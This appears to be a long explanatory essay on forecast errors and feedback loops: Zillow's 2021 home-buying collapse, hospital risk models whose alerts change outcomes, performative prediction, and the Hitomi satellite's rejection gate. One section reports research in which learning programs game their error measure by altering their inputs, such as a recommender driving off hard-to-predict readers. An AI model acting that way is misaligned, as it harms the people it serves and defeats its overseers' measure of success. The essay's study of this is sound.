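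Fortune (2021) reported that Rich Barton, Zillow's co-founder and chief executive, told investors the business depended on accurately forecasting home prices three to six months ahead. When Zillow made an offer in April, it had to predict the home's sale price between July and October, and it learned the error only when it resold the home.

### Why unbiased forecasts can lead to overpaying

Suppose Zillow makes offers on 200 homes, with no repairs or fees. Half the offers are 10% too high and half are 10% too low, so the errors average zero. Owners accept every high offer and a quarter of the low ones, so Zillow buys 100 homes for too much and 25 for too little. It overpays for 80% of the homes it buys, and the average error across all 125 purchases is 0.8 × 10% − 0.2 × 10% = +6%, where a positive error means the offer was too high.

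The table keeps the same acceptance rule and changes only the share of offers that are too high.

| Offers that are too high | Average error on all offers | Offers that owners accept | Purchases at too high a price | Average error on purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −4% | 47.5% | 63% | +2.6% |
| 50% | 0% | 62.5% | 80% | +6.0% |
| 70% | +4% | 77.5% | 90% | +8.1% |

In the top row the offers are too low on average, but Zillow still overpays for most of the homes it buys. In the bottom row it buys the most homes at the worst prices. A company that wants to grow could easily mistake the higher acceptance rate for success.

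Subtracting the average error on purchases from future offers would not stop Zillow from overpaying, because owners would reject more of the low offers. If Zillow lowered every offer by 6 percentage points, half would be 4% too high and half 16% too low. Suppose owners still accepted all of the first group but only one in 20 of the second. Zillow would buy 105 homes instead of 125 and still overpay by 3% on average.

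Lenders have a harder version of this problem because they never see how rejected applicants would have repaid. When an owner turns Zillow down, the home often sells to someone else, and in most US states the price is public. Those sales are an imperfect check, since the other buyer gets the home without Zillow's renovation, but they could show whether Zillow's offers were too high in general or only on the homes it bought.

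### From record purchases to closure in 2021

Zillow told investors that it aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month. In the second quarter of 2021 it bought 3,805 homes, more than twice as many as in the first quarter, and sold 2,086. It was targeting an average return within 2 percentage points of break-even, but the homes it sold that quarter returned 5.76%. In the *Z Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), managers said that they had strengthened their offers and expected price growth to slow.

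In the third quarter Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 18 October Zillow confirmed that it had stopped buying more homes for the rest of the year, and blamed a renovation backlog. By 1 November it was offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

The next day Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected another $240 million to $265 million in losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Barton's stated reason for the closure was that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Managers also said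 the business would need too much capital, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

On the earnings call that day, Zillow (2021) forecast a loss of 5% to 7% on the homes it would sell in the fourth quarter. On a $400,000 home, that would be a loss of $20,000 to $28,000, compared with a gain of about $23,000 in the second quarter.

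*Zillow changes its 2022 real estate outlook* (Lambert, 2021) reported that two weeks after the closure, Zillow raised its forecast for national house-price growth over the next 12 months from 11.7% to 13.6%. For Zillow to lose money on the homes it had bought, prices only had to grow more slowly than it had assumed when it set its offers. Its forecast of those losses was also too pessimistic. In February 2022, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling the remaining homes faster and at better returns than it had projected.

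### Correcting for recent errors in a turning market

Correcting for recent errors helped improve the flu estimates, but it can make a forecast worse when outcomes take months to arrive and the market changes direction in the meantime. In the invented example below, a company always forecasts that prices will rise 3% between purchase and resale. Homes bought in one quarter sell in the next, so when the company sets its offers for quarter 5, its latest results are for homes bought in quarter 3 and sold in quarter 4. The corrected forecast adjusts the fixed 3% forecast by its error on those homes.

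| Quarter of purchase | Actual price growth before resale | Error of the fixed 3% forecast | Corrected forecast | Error of the corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0 | | |
| 2 | 6% | −3 | | |
| 3 | 8% | −5 | 3% | −5 |
| 4 | 7% | −4 | 6% | −1 |
| 5 | 3% | 0 | 8% | +5 |
| 6 | 2% | +1 | 7% | +5 |
| 7 | 3% | 0 | 3% | 0 |

The correction works while growth stays high, cutting the error in quarter 4 from 4 points to 1, but it then makes the forecasts for quarters 5 and 6 much worse. Over quarters 3 to 7, it raises the average size of the error from 2.0 points to 3.2.

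Forecasts that are too high and too low have very different costs for a company that buys homes. If the forecast is 5 points too low, many owners decline the offer and the company loses some business. If it is 5 points too high, most owners accept, so the company makes most of its purchases in the quarters when its correction is wrong.

Zillow's 2021 results resemble this pattern. Its forecasts were too low in the first half of the year, and it raised its offers before price growth slowed. The shareholders allege that Zillow missed its purchase targets in June because its algorithms had underestimated price growth, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*. The public record does not show how much of the increase in offers came from a correction by the model and how much from managers.

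### What the shareholders allege

A shareholder sued Zillow in November 2021, and another investor, Jeremy Jaeger, became the lead plaintiff in 2022. In Hagens Berman's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), Jaeger's lawyers allege that Zillow began a secret programme called Project Ketchup in March 2021 to catch up with its competitors. Managers allegedly added "overlays" of up to 7% to the algorithm's prices. According to an earlier ruling, summarised in Midpage's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2022), the alleged increases were 4 to 8 percentage points.

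The shareholders say that Zillow misled them on 5 August 2021 by crediting its record purchases to better pricing models. They also allege that Zillow cut the scope of renovations and the rates it paid contractors, so contractors turned down work and unsold homes piled up. As evidence that the overlays contributed, they note that Zillow reported overpaying by 5% to 7% on average, about the size of the overlays.

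In its *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026), Zillow responds that its pricing models did improve, but that later data showed the improvement was too small to make the business viable. It says that it never promised to predict prices perfectly, and that investors already knew about its forecast errors. Zillow does not seem to dispute that it used overlays. According to the appeals court's ruling, reproduced in Zillow's *Application for Extension of Time* (2026), the company argued that it first revealed them on 9 and 17 November 2021, after the announcement that caused the largest fall in its share price. The dispute is mainly about what investors were told and what moved the share price.

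No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The district court allowed investors who bought shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021 to sue as a group, and the appeals court upheld that decision in September 2025. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the appeals court's ruling on 5 October 2026, according to its docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow’s SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026) gives the trial date as 13 September 2027.

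### Forecast error, selection, slow resale or risk appetite

Forecast error best explains the changes in direction. Returns were far above target in the second quarter, Zillow expected them to be far below it in the fourth, and the final sales went better than Zillow had projected. Buying more homes gives little protection against this kind of error. If each home had its own independent error of 10%, the average over 9,680 homes would typically be off by only 0.1%. But a 5-point error in the market-wide forecast affects every home, so the average is off by 5 points however many homes the company buys.

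Selection pushes the average error on purchases towards overpaying, so it cannot explain the good second quarter, but it could have made the third quarter worse. Once offers became too high, owners would have accepted more of them, and purchases did rise to two and a half times the previous quarter's number. The alleged overlays, or more owners asking for offers, could also have caused that rise. To separate these explanations, Zillow would have to compare its errors on the homes it bought with its errors on the homes whose owners declined its offers and later sold to someone else.

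Slow resale is a weak explanation for the write-down, which Zillow attributed to the prices it had paid. Resale was slow enough that, at the third quarter's rate of sales, Zillow would have needed more than three quarters to sell the homes it bought in that quarter alone, and it blamed limited renovation and resale capacity for missing its revenue forecast. Delay raises the cost of financing and maintaining a home, and it means relying on a forecast for longer than the three to six months it was meant for. But in a rising market, the home's price also goes up during the delay. At growth of 13.6% a year, three more months would add about 3%, or $13,000 on a $400,000 home.

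How much Zillow lost from each forecast error depended on how much risk it chose to take. If it had bought 3,805 homes again in the third quarter, a proportionally smaller write-down would have been about $120 million instead of $304 million. If the allegation about the overlays is right, they were also a choice about risk, and they could have caused losses even with perfect forecasts. For example, if the model correctly forecasts that a home will bring in $400,000 after costs and a manager raises the offer to $428,000, the company loses $28,000 on the home even though the forecast was right.

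The overlays were about as large as the overpayment, which suggests that they caused it, but a forecast error of 5% to 7% would have produced the same average. A better test would compare losses on homes with large and small overlays bought in the same city and month. For this, the company would need to record the model's forecast, the overlay and the final offer for every home, because the purchase price alone doesn't show whether the model or the manager was wrong.

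### What Zillow's errors could have shown earlier

Zillow made a profit in the second quarter, but its 5.76% return was almost three times the upper limit of its target range, a warning that its forecasts were unreliable. A monitor that checked for errors in both directions would have raised an alarm before the record purchases of the third quarter, though it could not have predicted that the next large error would be a loss.

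Waiting for resales would have delayed the detection of forecast errors and probably made them look smaller. Most of the homes sold in the third quarter must have been bought earlier, when prices were rising faster. Homes in high demand also tend to sell first, while overpriced ones stay on the market, so the first resales from any group of purchases usually have better results than the group as a whole.

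Zillow could have checked its forecasts before homes resold by re-estimating the value of every unsold home each week and comparing the result with the forecast it had made at purchase. It could also have tracked the share of owners who accepted its offers, which would have been available within days. A sudden rise in that share could mean that offers were too high or that a competitor had stopped buying, so it would be a good reason to check a sample of recent offers before making more.

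On 31 October 2021, analysts at the investment bank KeyBanc reported that Zillow was listing many homes for less than it had paid. Zillow could have made this comparison sooner with its own records. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Zillow argued that investors were not misled, because press and analyst reports had quantified its forecasting difficulties seven times before the closure without moving the share price. This also means that people outside the company had measured the errors before the write-down.

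## Hospital risk models whose warnings change the outcome

A hospital risk model can change the outcome it predicts, because doctors treat the patients it flags and the treatment may work. Its errors then reflect both the model and the treatment. Zillow's forecasts, by contrast, had little effect on what the homes it bought later sold for, though it could see its forecast errors only on those homes.

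### Kidney injury models that overestimated the risk

Some drift in clinical models is easy to find in their errors. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, tested seven kinds of model on patients at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, including models that predicted kidney injury during a hospital stay. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, report that the models were trained on patients admitted in 2003 and that their AUCs stayed at around 0.75 through 2012. Over those years the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every model overestimated the risk by a growing margin.

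A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed this, because the AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. By 2012, a model still predicting 7.7% on average would have overestimated the average risk by about a quarter. Davis found that regression models lost calibration faster than random forests and neural networks, so the choice of method affects how often a model needs checking.

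EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so the ratio of predicted to actual deaths grew from 1.4 to 2.7. Patients had become older, which raised their scores. Anaesthesia and care after surgery had improved, and surgeons may have become more willing to operate on risky patients as a result. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

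These records are now more than a decade old, but the usual remedy is still to refit the model or adjust its probabilities using recent outcomes. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) reported that updating models on a fixed schedule is inefficient and sometimes makes them worse. Its researchers built a system that compares predictions with outcomes as they arrive, warns the hospital's IT staff when the two diverge, and selects data for the update.

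### The sepsis alert that Michigan switched off

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the decision to the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. This change is an example of concept drift, because a fever that had pointed to a bacterial infection was now often a sign of the virus.

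Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts in the week three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with alerts in the week three weeks after it. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Alerts per day rose from 953 to 1,363 even though the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations.

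The change in the mix of patients explains part of this. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen to 14% with no additional alerts. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new kinds of patient or from sicker ones. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we cannot tell from their figures how many of these alerts were wrong. Three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, Michigan acted on nurses' complaints about too many alerts.

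Finlayson and colleagues also list new treatments as a cause of drift. Statins, which lower cholesterol, made older models of heart disease risk inaccurate because fewer patients had the predicted heart attacks. The same thing can happen when the model's own alert prompts the treatment.

### How a working alert makes its model look wrong

Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 30% risk of kidney injury. The hospital sends an alert for any risk of 20% or more, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Only 15% of the group then develop the injury, so the model seems to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. The hospital retrains it on the new outcomes, and it now predicts 15% for similar patients. This is below the alert threshold, so doctors stop giving the treatment and the injury rate returns to 30%.

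| Period | Predicted risk | Alert and treatment | Injuries per 1,000 patients | Apparent fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 150 | Risk overestimated twofold |
| 2 | 15% | No | 300 | Risk underestimated twofold |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 150 | Risk overestimated twofold |
| 4 | 15% | No | 300 | Risk underestimated twofold |

Over four periods, 900 patients have the injury, compared with 600 if the hospital had kept using the original model. Each retrained model fits the latest data perfectly, but its next prediction is still wrong by a factor of two.

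Retraining on all the data collected, including the data from before the alert, would make the swings smaller but not end them. The predicted risk would hover around 20%, rising above the alert line and falling below it. Doctors would treat the group in about two periods out of three, and the average injury rate would be 20%.

The error in period 1 could also be because the true risk had fallen to 15% for some other reason and the treatment does nothing. This is realistic, since kidney injuries in the Veterans Affairs hospitals did become less common. If this explanation is right, the hospital should correct the model and could stop the treatment. But if doctors treated every flagged patient, the outcomes would be the same under both explanations, so no test of the errors could tell them apart.

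Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) state in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that, in general, the better a model and the treatment it prompts work, the faster the model will seem to degrade. The invented example below has two groups of equal size, one with a 30% risk and one with a 10% risk, and doctors treat only the first.

| Share of injuries the treatment prevents | Injury rate in the treated group | Predicted risk divided by actual rate | AUC |
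|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 1 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 15% | 2 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 6% | 5 | 0.43 |

With the best treatment, flagged patients do better than the others, so the model's AUC falls below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. If a team removed the model because of its AUC, most of the injuries would return. Lenert and colleagues therefore argue that refitting may not be the best response, and that models should include the treatments as well as the outcome.

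### A simulation of retraining in intensive care

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated these effects using the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes the three scenarios, and ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the model does not flag.

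| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital uses a model of death risk, then retrains it once | Model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses a kidney injury model, then trains a new model of death risk | New model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

If a model's specificity fell by 39%, from 80% to 48.8%, false alarms per 1,000 healthy patients would rise from 200 to 512. The loss occurs because the records now contain patients who looked very ill, received treatment and survived. A model trained on those records gives the warning signs too little weight and distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones less accurately.

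In the second scenario, one model's alerts can make a later model inaccurate before anyone has used it. Kidney injury can lead to death, so a kidney alert that works also prevents some deaths. A model of death risk trained later on those patients' data then underestimates how dangerous early signs of kidney trouble are without the alert. Its developers may not know that the alert existed.

Vaid and colleagues studied simulated alerts, so the size of these losses in a real hospital is uncertain. Alerts damage the data only when doctors act on them, so the losses would depend on how often they do and how well the treatment works.

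### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A model can also make its predictions come true, which is more dangerous because the model then looks better after the hospital starts using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses as its main example a hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with advanced cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that uses tumour growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months, and then gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best outlook. Fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook but respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it was helping.

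Suppose 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive six months with radiotherapy and 25% without.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's predicted survival | 70% | 50% | |
| Survival when everyone had radiotherapy | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Survival when the model guides treatment | 70% | 25% | 0.73 |

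With groups of equal size, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.73 because the gap between the groups has widened. However, a quarter of the patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner when they would otherwise have lived for six months. A monitor that tracks only the AUC would record an improvement.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in the AUC means when the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same:

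| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

Only one group's treatment changes in each row, so a change in the gap between the groups shows whether that group did better or worse. In the researchers' simulations, the AUC of a harmful model could rise by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. They intend the table for checking models that hospitals have already adopted without a proper trial, and advise against relying on it for new models. The table has limited use because hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one.

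Calibration does reveal the fault in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicts 50% survival for the second group and only 25% survive. The researchers prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it cannot have changed any outcome. Either doctors treated patients as before, or the change in treatment had no effect. A calibrated model that helps or harms patients must therefore lose its calibration. If nothing else has changed since the hospital started using the model, fewer deaths than predicted suggest benefit and more suggest harm.

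Retraining can make a harmful prediction permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the hypothetical case of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival, and doctors exclude anyone below 10% from ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The patient dies without it. Retrained on such deaths, the model predicts even lower survival for the next transplant patient. The kidney alert recovers when injuries return, but here doctors keep withholding ECMO from these patients and so never learn whether it would have saved them.

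### The theory of performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of predictions that influence their own outcomes. Their examples include a bank that charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. The theory replaces the usual average error with

PR(θ) = E_{Z ~ D(θ)} [ℓ(Z; θ)]

θ stands for the model's parameters, Z for a case with its inputs and outcome, and ℓ for the error on that case. D(θ) is the mix of cases and outcomes that results when people act on the model with those parameters. Unlike in ordinary machine learning, D depends on which model the developer chooses. The developer therefore has to judge each candidate model on the cases and outcomes that its own use would produce, but usually has data only from the use of past models.

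A model is stable if retraining it on the outcomes that follow from its use gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if small changes in the model's parameters change the outcomes little enough and the error measure meets some technical conditions. Otherwise, retraining may never reach one.

The kidney alert violates the condition that small changes in predictions cause only small changes in outcomes. When the predicted risk falls from 20.1% to 19.9%, treatment stops and the injury rate doubles. No prediction is stable, because predictions of 20% or more lead to an injury rate of 15%, while lower predictions lead to a rate of 30%. If the hospital lowered the alert threshold to 10%, a prediction of 15% would be stable and treatment would continue.

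Retraining would also settle if doctors increased the intensity of treatment gradually with predicted risk. Suppose this made the injury rate 30% minus half the prediction. A prediction of 30% would produce a rate of 15%, a prediction of 15% would produce 22.5%, and further rounds would approach 20%, where the prediction and the rate agree. The model would then be perfectly calibrated, but more patients would have the injury than if all of them had received full treatment, so a stable model does not necessarily mean that patients do well.

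A stable model does not always have the lowest error. In an example based on one by Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. If the forecast is 75%, the chance is also 75%, so the forecast is right. A forecast of 83% raises the chance only to about 77%, so it is wrong. But its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

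The theory assumes that using the same model at different times produces the same outcomes. That is doubtful in a hospital, where doctors may trust an alert in its first month and ignore it in its tenth. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that accuracy may conflict with the purpose of a prediction. When doctors predict an illness to prevent it, the best result is for the prediction to turn out wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's usual aim as finding models that work well on the data that results from their use. That aim makes sense for a traffic forecast, but patients need more than accurate predictions.

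### Learners that lower their error by changing their inputs

The exaggerated coin forecast lowers its error by making the world easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether machine-learning programs would find this kind of solution by themselves. In one of its examples, a news site scores its recommendation software on how well it predicts clicks. The score rises if the software predicts better, but also if it drives away readers whose tastes are hard to predict.

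In the simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the intended solution is to always predict zero. Whenever the program's prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number becomes exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises its error from 1 to about 1.25 but removes the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25.

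Learners given ordinary training passed this test. Ordinary training adjusts each prediction according to its immediate error, and by that measure a prediction above 0.5 is always a mistake. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The learners now often failed, although nobody had changed the error measure or told the program to influence anything. The selection step compared results after many predictions, and by then a learner that had made its first number easy to predict had the lower error.

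The researchers also simulated a news recommender. With population-based training, readers' interests drifted earlier, faster and further, and the set of readers changed more at the same level of accuracy. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations affect readers, it shows what selection can amplify, but not how much real recommenders change their users.

As a remedy, they moved each learner among several copies of the environment so that it would not benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

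A hospital could set up a similar selection step without any special algorithm by trying several risk models on different wards and keeping the one with the highest AUC after six months. In the radiotherapy example, the model led doctors to withdraw a useful treatment, which raised its AUC to 0.73. A hospital could therefore keep such a model because of the deaths it had caused.

### Remedies and what they cost

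The hospital needs to know what would happen to flagged patients without the alert. The easiest first step is to record, for every patient, whether an alert appeared, whether anyone acted on it and what treatment followed. Vaid and colleagues recommend this, and most other remedies depend on these records. Collecting them takes staff time and requires changes to the records system.

Records alone can mislead because doctors do not choose whom to treat at random. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients. Without treatment, the sicker half would have a 40% risk and the other half a 20% risk. Treatment halves both risks. Doctors treat 80% of the sicker patients and 20% of the others.

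| Flagged patients | Number | Injuries | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 500 | 90 | 18% |
| Untreated | 500 | 120 | 24% |
| Risk if no one had treatment | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The treatment prevents half of injuries but seems to prevent only a quarter. A model trained on all the flagged patients would predict a risk of 21%, and one trained only on the untreated patients would predict 24%, when the true risk is 30%.

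Causal adjustment corrects this by comparing treated and untreated patients who are otherwise alike. Among the sicker patients, 20% of the treated and 40% of the untreated have the injury. Among the others, the rates are 10% and 20%. Both comparisons correctly show that treatment halves the risk, and the hospital can build a model that predicts each patient's risk with and without treatment. Treating more patients would not by itself make this model less accurate, as long as the treatment's effect stayed the same.

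The adjustment works only if the records contain whatever made doctors treat some patients and not others, such as the severity of the illness. It also requires that some patients of each kind went untreated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say such models need either large, detailed trials or records that include every important influence on treatment.

Withholding alerts at random avoids that assumption. For example, a hospital could suppress the alert for 100 randomly chosen patients out of 1,000 with a 30% risk. If no one treats those 100 without an alert, about 30 of them will have the injury instead of 15. The estimate of the untreated risk will have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 30% from 15%. Suppressing 20 alerts would lead to about three additional injuries instead of 15, but the standard error would be about 10 points, which might be too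 large to distinguish the two risks.

Deliberately withholding a treatment known to work would be hard to defend. Withholding alerts for some patients is easiest to justify when the hospital does not yet know whether the alerts help, which is also when it has the most to learn. Some doctors would notice the danger without an alert and treat the patient anyway, so comparing patients with and without alerts would measure what the alerts add to ordinary care. The hospital needs to know this to decide whether to keep them.

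Randomising staff instead of patients prevents the same doctor from seeing alerts for some patients but not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers have access to the model and the rest work without it. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review, cites the CONCERN trial of an early warning system based on nurses' records. In preliminary results, the system reduced deaths by 35.6% and the length of hospital stays by 11.2%. A cluster trial needs many wards or caregivers, because patients with the same staff tend to have similar outcomes, and it gives little information about how the model will perform in later years.

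Comparing outcomes before and after the launch is much easier, but other changes during the same period can distort the result. Kidney injuries in the Veterans Affairs hospitals fell by about a fifth between 2003 and 2012. If the hospitals had launched a useless alert in 2003, it would have appeared in such a comparison to prevent about one injury in five.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a new model silently at first, without showing its output to clinicians. The model cannot influence its own errors during this period, though other models still can, so these errors can serve as a reference for later ones. However, patients don't benefit from the model during this period, and hospitals cannot learn from it what will happen once doctors respond to the model's output.

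### Monitoring clinical AI in 2025 and 2026

Current advice still concentrates on accuracy. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of methods for detecting and correcting decline in medical AI, defines a model as degraded, when outcomes are known, if a measure such as accuracy or AUC falls more than a set amount below its level at validation. By that definition, the kidney model has degraded because its AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.56, even though treatment given after its warnings prevented half of the injuries.

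*Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of several clinical AI systems in use, found that calibration declined earlier and further than the AUC, which often stayed acceptable for long periods. The decline was more strongly associated with missing inputs, late data and changes in which inputs were available than with changes in patients' characteristics or in how common the outcome was. These data problems often appeared before calibration got worse, and a hospital can track them without waiting for outcomes. Because the finding is only an association, a hospital would still have to check whether a particular loss of calibration came from faulty data or from a treatment that worked.

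Regulators also watch mainly for a loss of accuracy, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues. The FDA's guiding principles call for monitoring after launch, and let a manufacturer describe planned updates in its first application for approval so that it need not reapply for each one. The European Medicines Agency's paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines also recommends planned monitoring, but only of predictive performance. If an approved plan required a manufacturer to retrain the model whenever calibration slipped, the kidney alert could go through its whole cycle of stopping and restarting treatment without breaking any rule.

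Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that regulators may sometimes need to require hospitals to track changes in treatment and patient outcomes as well. For the kidney alert, these records would show that injuries doubled in the same period that treatment stopped, a connection the model's errors alone would not reveal.

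## Readings treated as faulty in the Hitomi satellite and the ozone hole

In the hospital examples, treatment changed the outcomes that would have shown whether a model was right. A gate like the one in the weather example can also remove such evidence before anyone sees it, by rejecting measurements too far from the forecast. One such gate contributed to the loss of the Japanese satellite Hitomi in 2016. The popular story that another stopped NASA from discovering the ozone hole is mostly wrong.

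### Why systems need a gate

Sensors sometimes produce readings unrelated to what they measure, and a single one can ruin an estimate. The Kalman filter from the weather example forecasts 10 degrees with an error variance of 4, and its thermometer has an error variance of 1. The filter therefore corrects its forecast by 80% of each innovation, the gap between reading and forecast. If a transmission error turns a reading of 10 into 60, the estimate jumps to 50 degrees. The next three correct readings of 10 bring it down to 18, 11.6 and 10.3.

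A gate prevents this. Carpenter and D'Souza (2018), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, give the standard test, which rejects a reading when

d²/S > c

where d is the innovation, S its expected variance and c a limit taken from the chi-squared distribution. With one measurement and a limit of 9, the gate rejects anything more than three standard deviations from the forecast, which is 6.7 degrees in this example.

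Carpenter and D'Souza say that a filter for a linear problem does not need a gate. Spacecraft navigation mostly uses the extended Kalman filter, which treats curved relations as straight lines over short distances. Large corrections make that approximation inaccurate, so they consider a gate essential for this filter. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) reports that these filters have supported well over one hundred Space Shuttle missions and many others, and that nobody has ever attributed a failure to one.

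### When the forecast is what is wrong

The test uses only the distance between the reading and the forecast, so it cannot show which of them is wrong. If the bad reading of 60 arrives while the filter is starting up, before the gate is active, and moves the forecast to 50, the gate will then reject every correct reading of about 10 because it is 40 degrees away.

The filter in this example would eventually recover. Each time it rejects a reading, the gate widens because the variance of the forecast grows by 3.2, the allowance for error that builds up in one cycle. After 54 rejections the gate extends 40 degrees on each side, and the filter accepts the next reading. But if the forecast also drifts away from the truth by 1 degree per cycle, the gate never becomes wide enough, because the error grows in proportion to the number of cycles while the gate's width grows only with the square root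 of that number.

Hitomi's gate stayed fixed at 1 degree while its error grew by 21.7 degrees an hour.

### How Hitomi lost track of its orientation

The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) launched the X-ray observatory Hitomi on 17 February 2016 and planned to use it for three years. Hitomi broke up on 26 March. JAXA had spent ¥31 billion (about $286 million) on it, according to Scientific American's *Software Error Doomed Japanese Hitomi Spacecraft*.

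JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) explains how the satellite worked out where it was pointing. Gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, and the software added up these measurements to get its orientation. Gyroscopes have a small steady error, or bias, so the error in the calculated orientation grows over time. A bias of 0.01 degrees per second, for example, produces an error of 0.1 degrees after 10 seconds. A star tracker, a camera that recognises patterns of stars, measured the orientation directly. A Kalman filter compared the two orientations to estimate the bias, which the software subtracted from the gyroscope measurements.

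After each turn towards a new target, the software restarted the filter with a high gain so that it would settle quickly and leave more time for observations. This made the bias estimate jump briefly to a high value, until readings from the star tracker brought it back down. This had happened after earlier turns without causing trouble.

On 26 March the star tracker stopped supplying readings just after the jump, probably because it had too few bright stars in view. The bias estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour, although the real bias was only about 0.3. After subtracting the false bias, the software calculated that Hitomi was turning when it was not. The software tried to stop the turn by changing the speed of the reaction wheels, the flywheels that rotate the satellite, and this set Hitomi spinning.

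The star tracker resumed about four minutes after the jump, and its readings were correct. By then, the false rotation of 21.7 degrees per hour had put the calculated orientation off by about 1.4 degrees. The software ignored star tracker readings that differed from the calculated orientation by more than 1 degree, so it rejected the ones that would have corrected the error.

No ground station was in contact at the time, so JAXA reconstructed these minutes from later data and simulations.

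| Japan time, 26 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:01–03:22 | Hitomi turns to a new target. Contact with its main ground station ends at 03:13. |
| 03:20–04:00 | The Earth blocks the star tracker's view. |
| About 04:10 | The star tracker restarts, the bias estimate jumps, and the star tracker drops out. |
| About 04:14 | The star tracker resumes, and the gate rejects its readings. |
| 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52 | Contacts with stations in Spain and Australia begin. The data show an abnormal orientation. |
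| 10:06–10:10 | The wheels reach their limit, and the software switches to thrusters. |
| About 10:37 | The satellite breaks up. |

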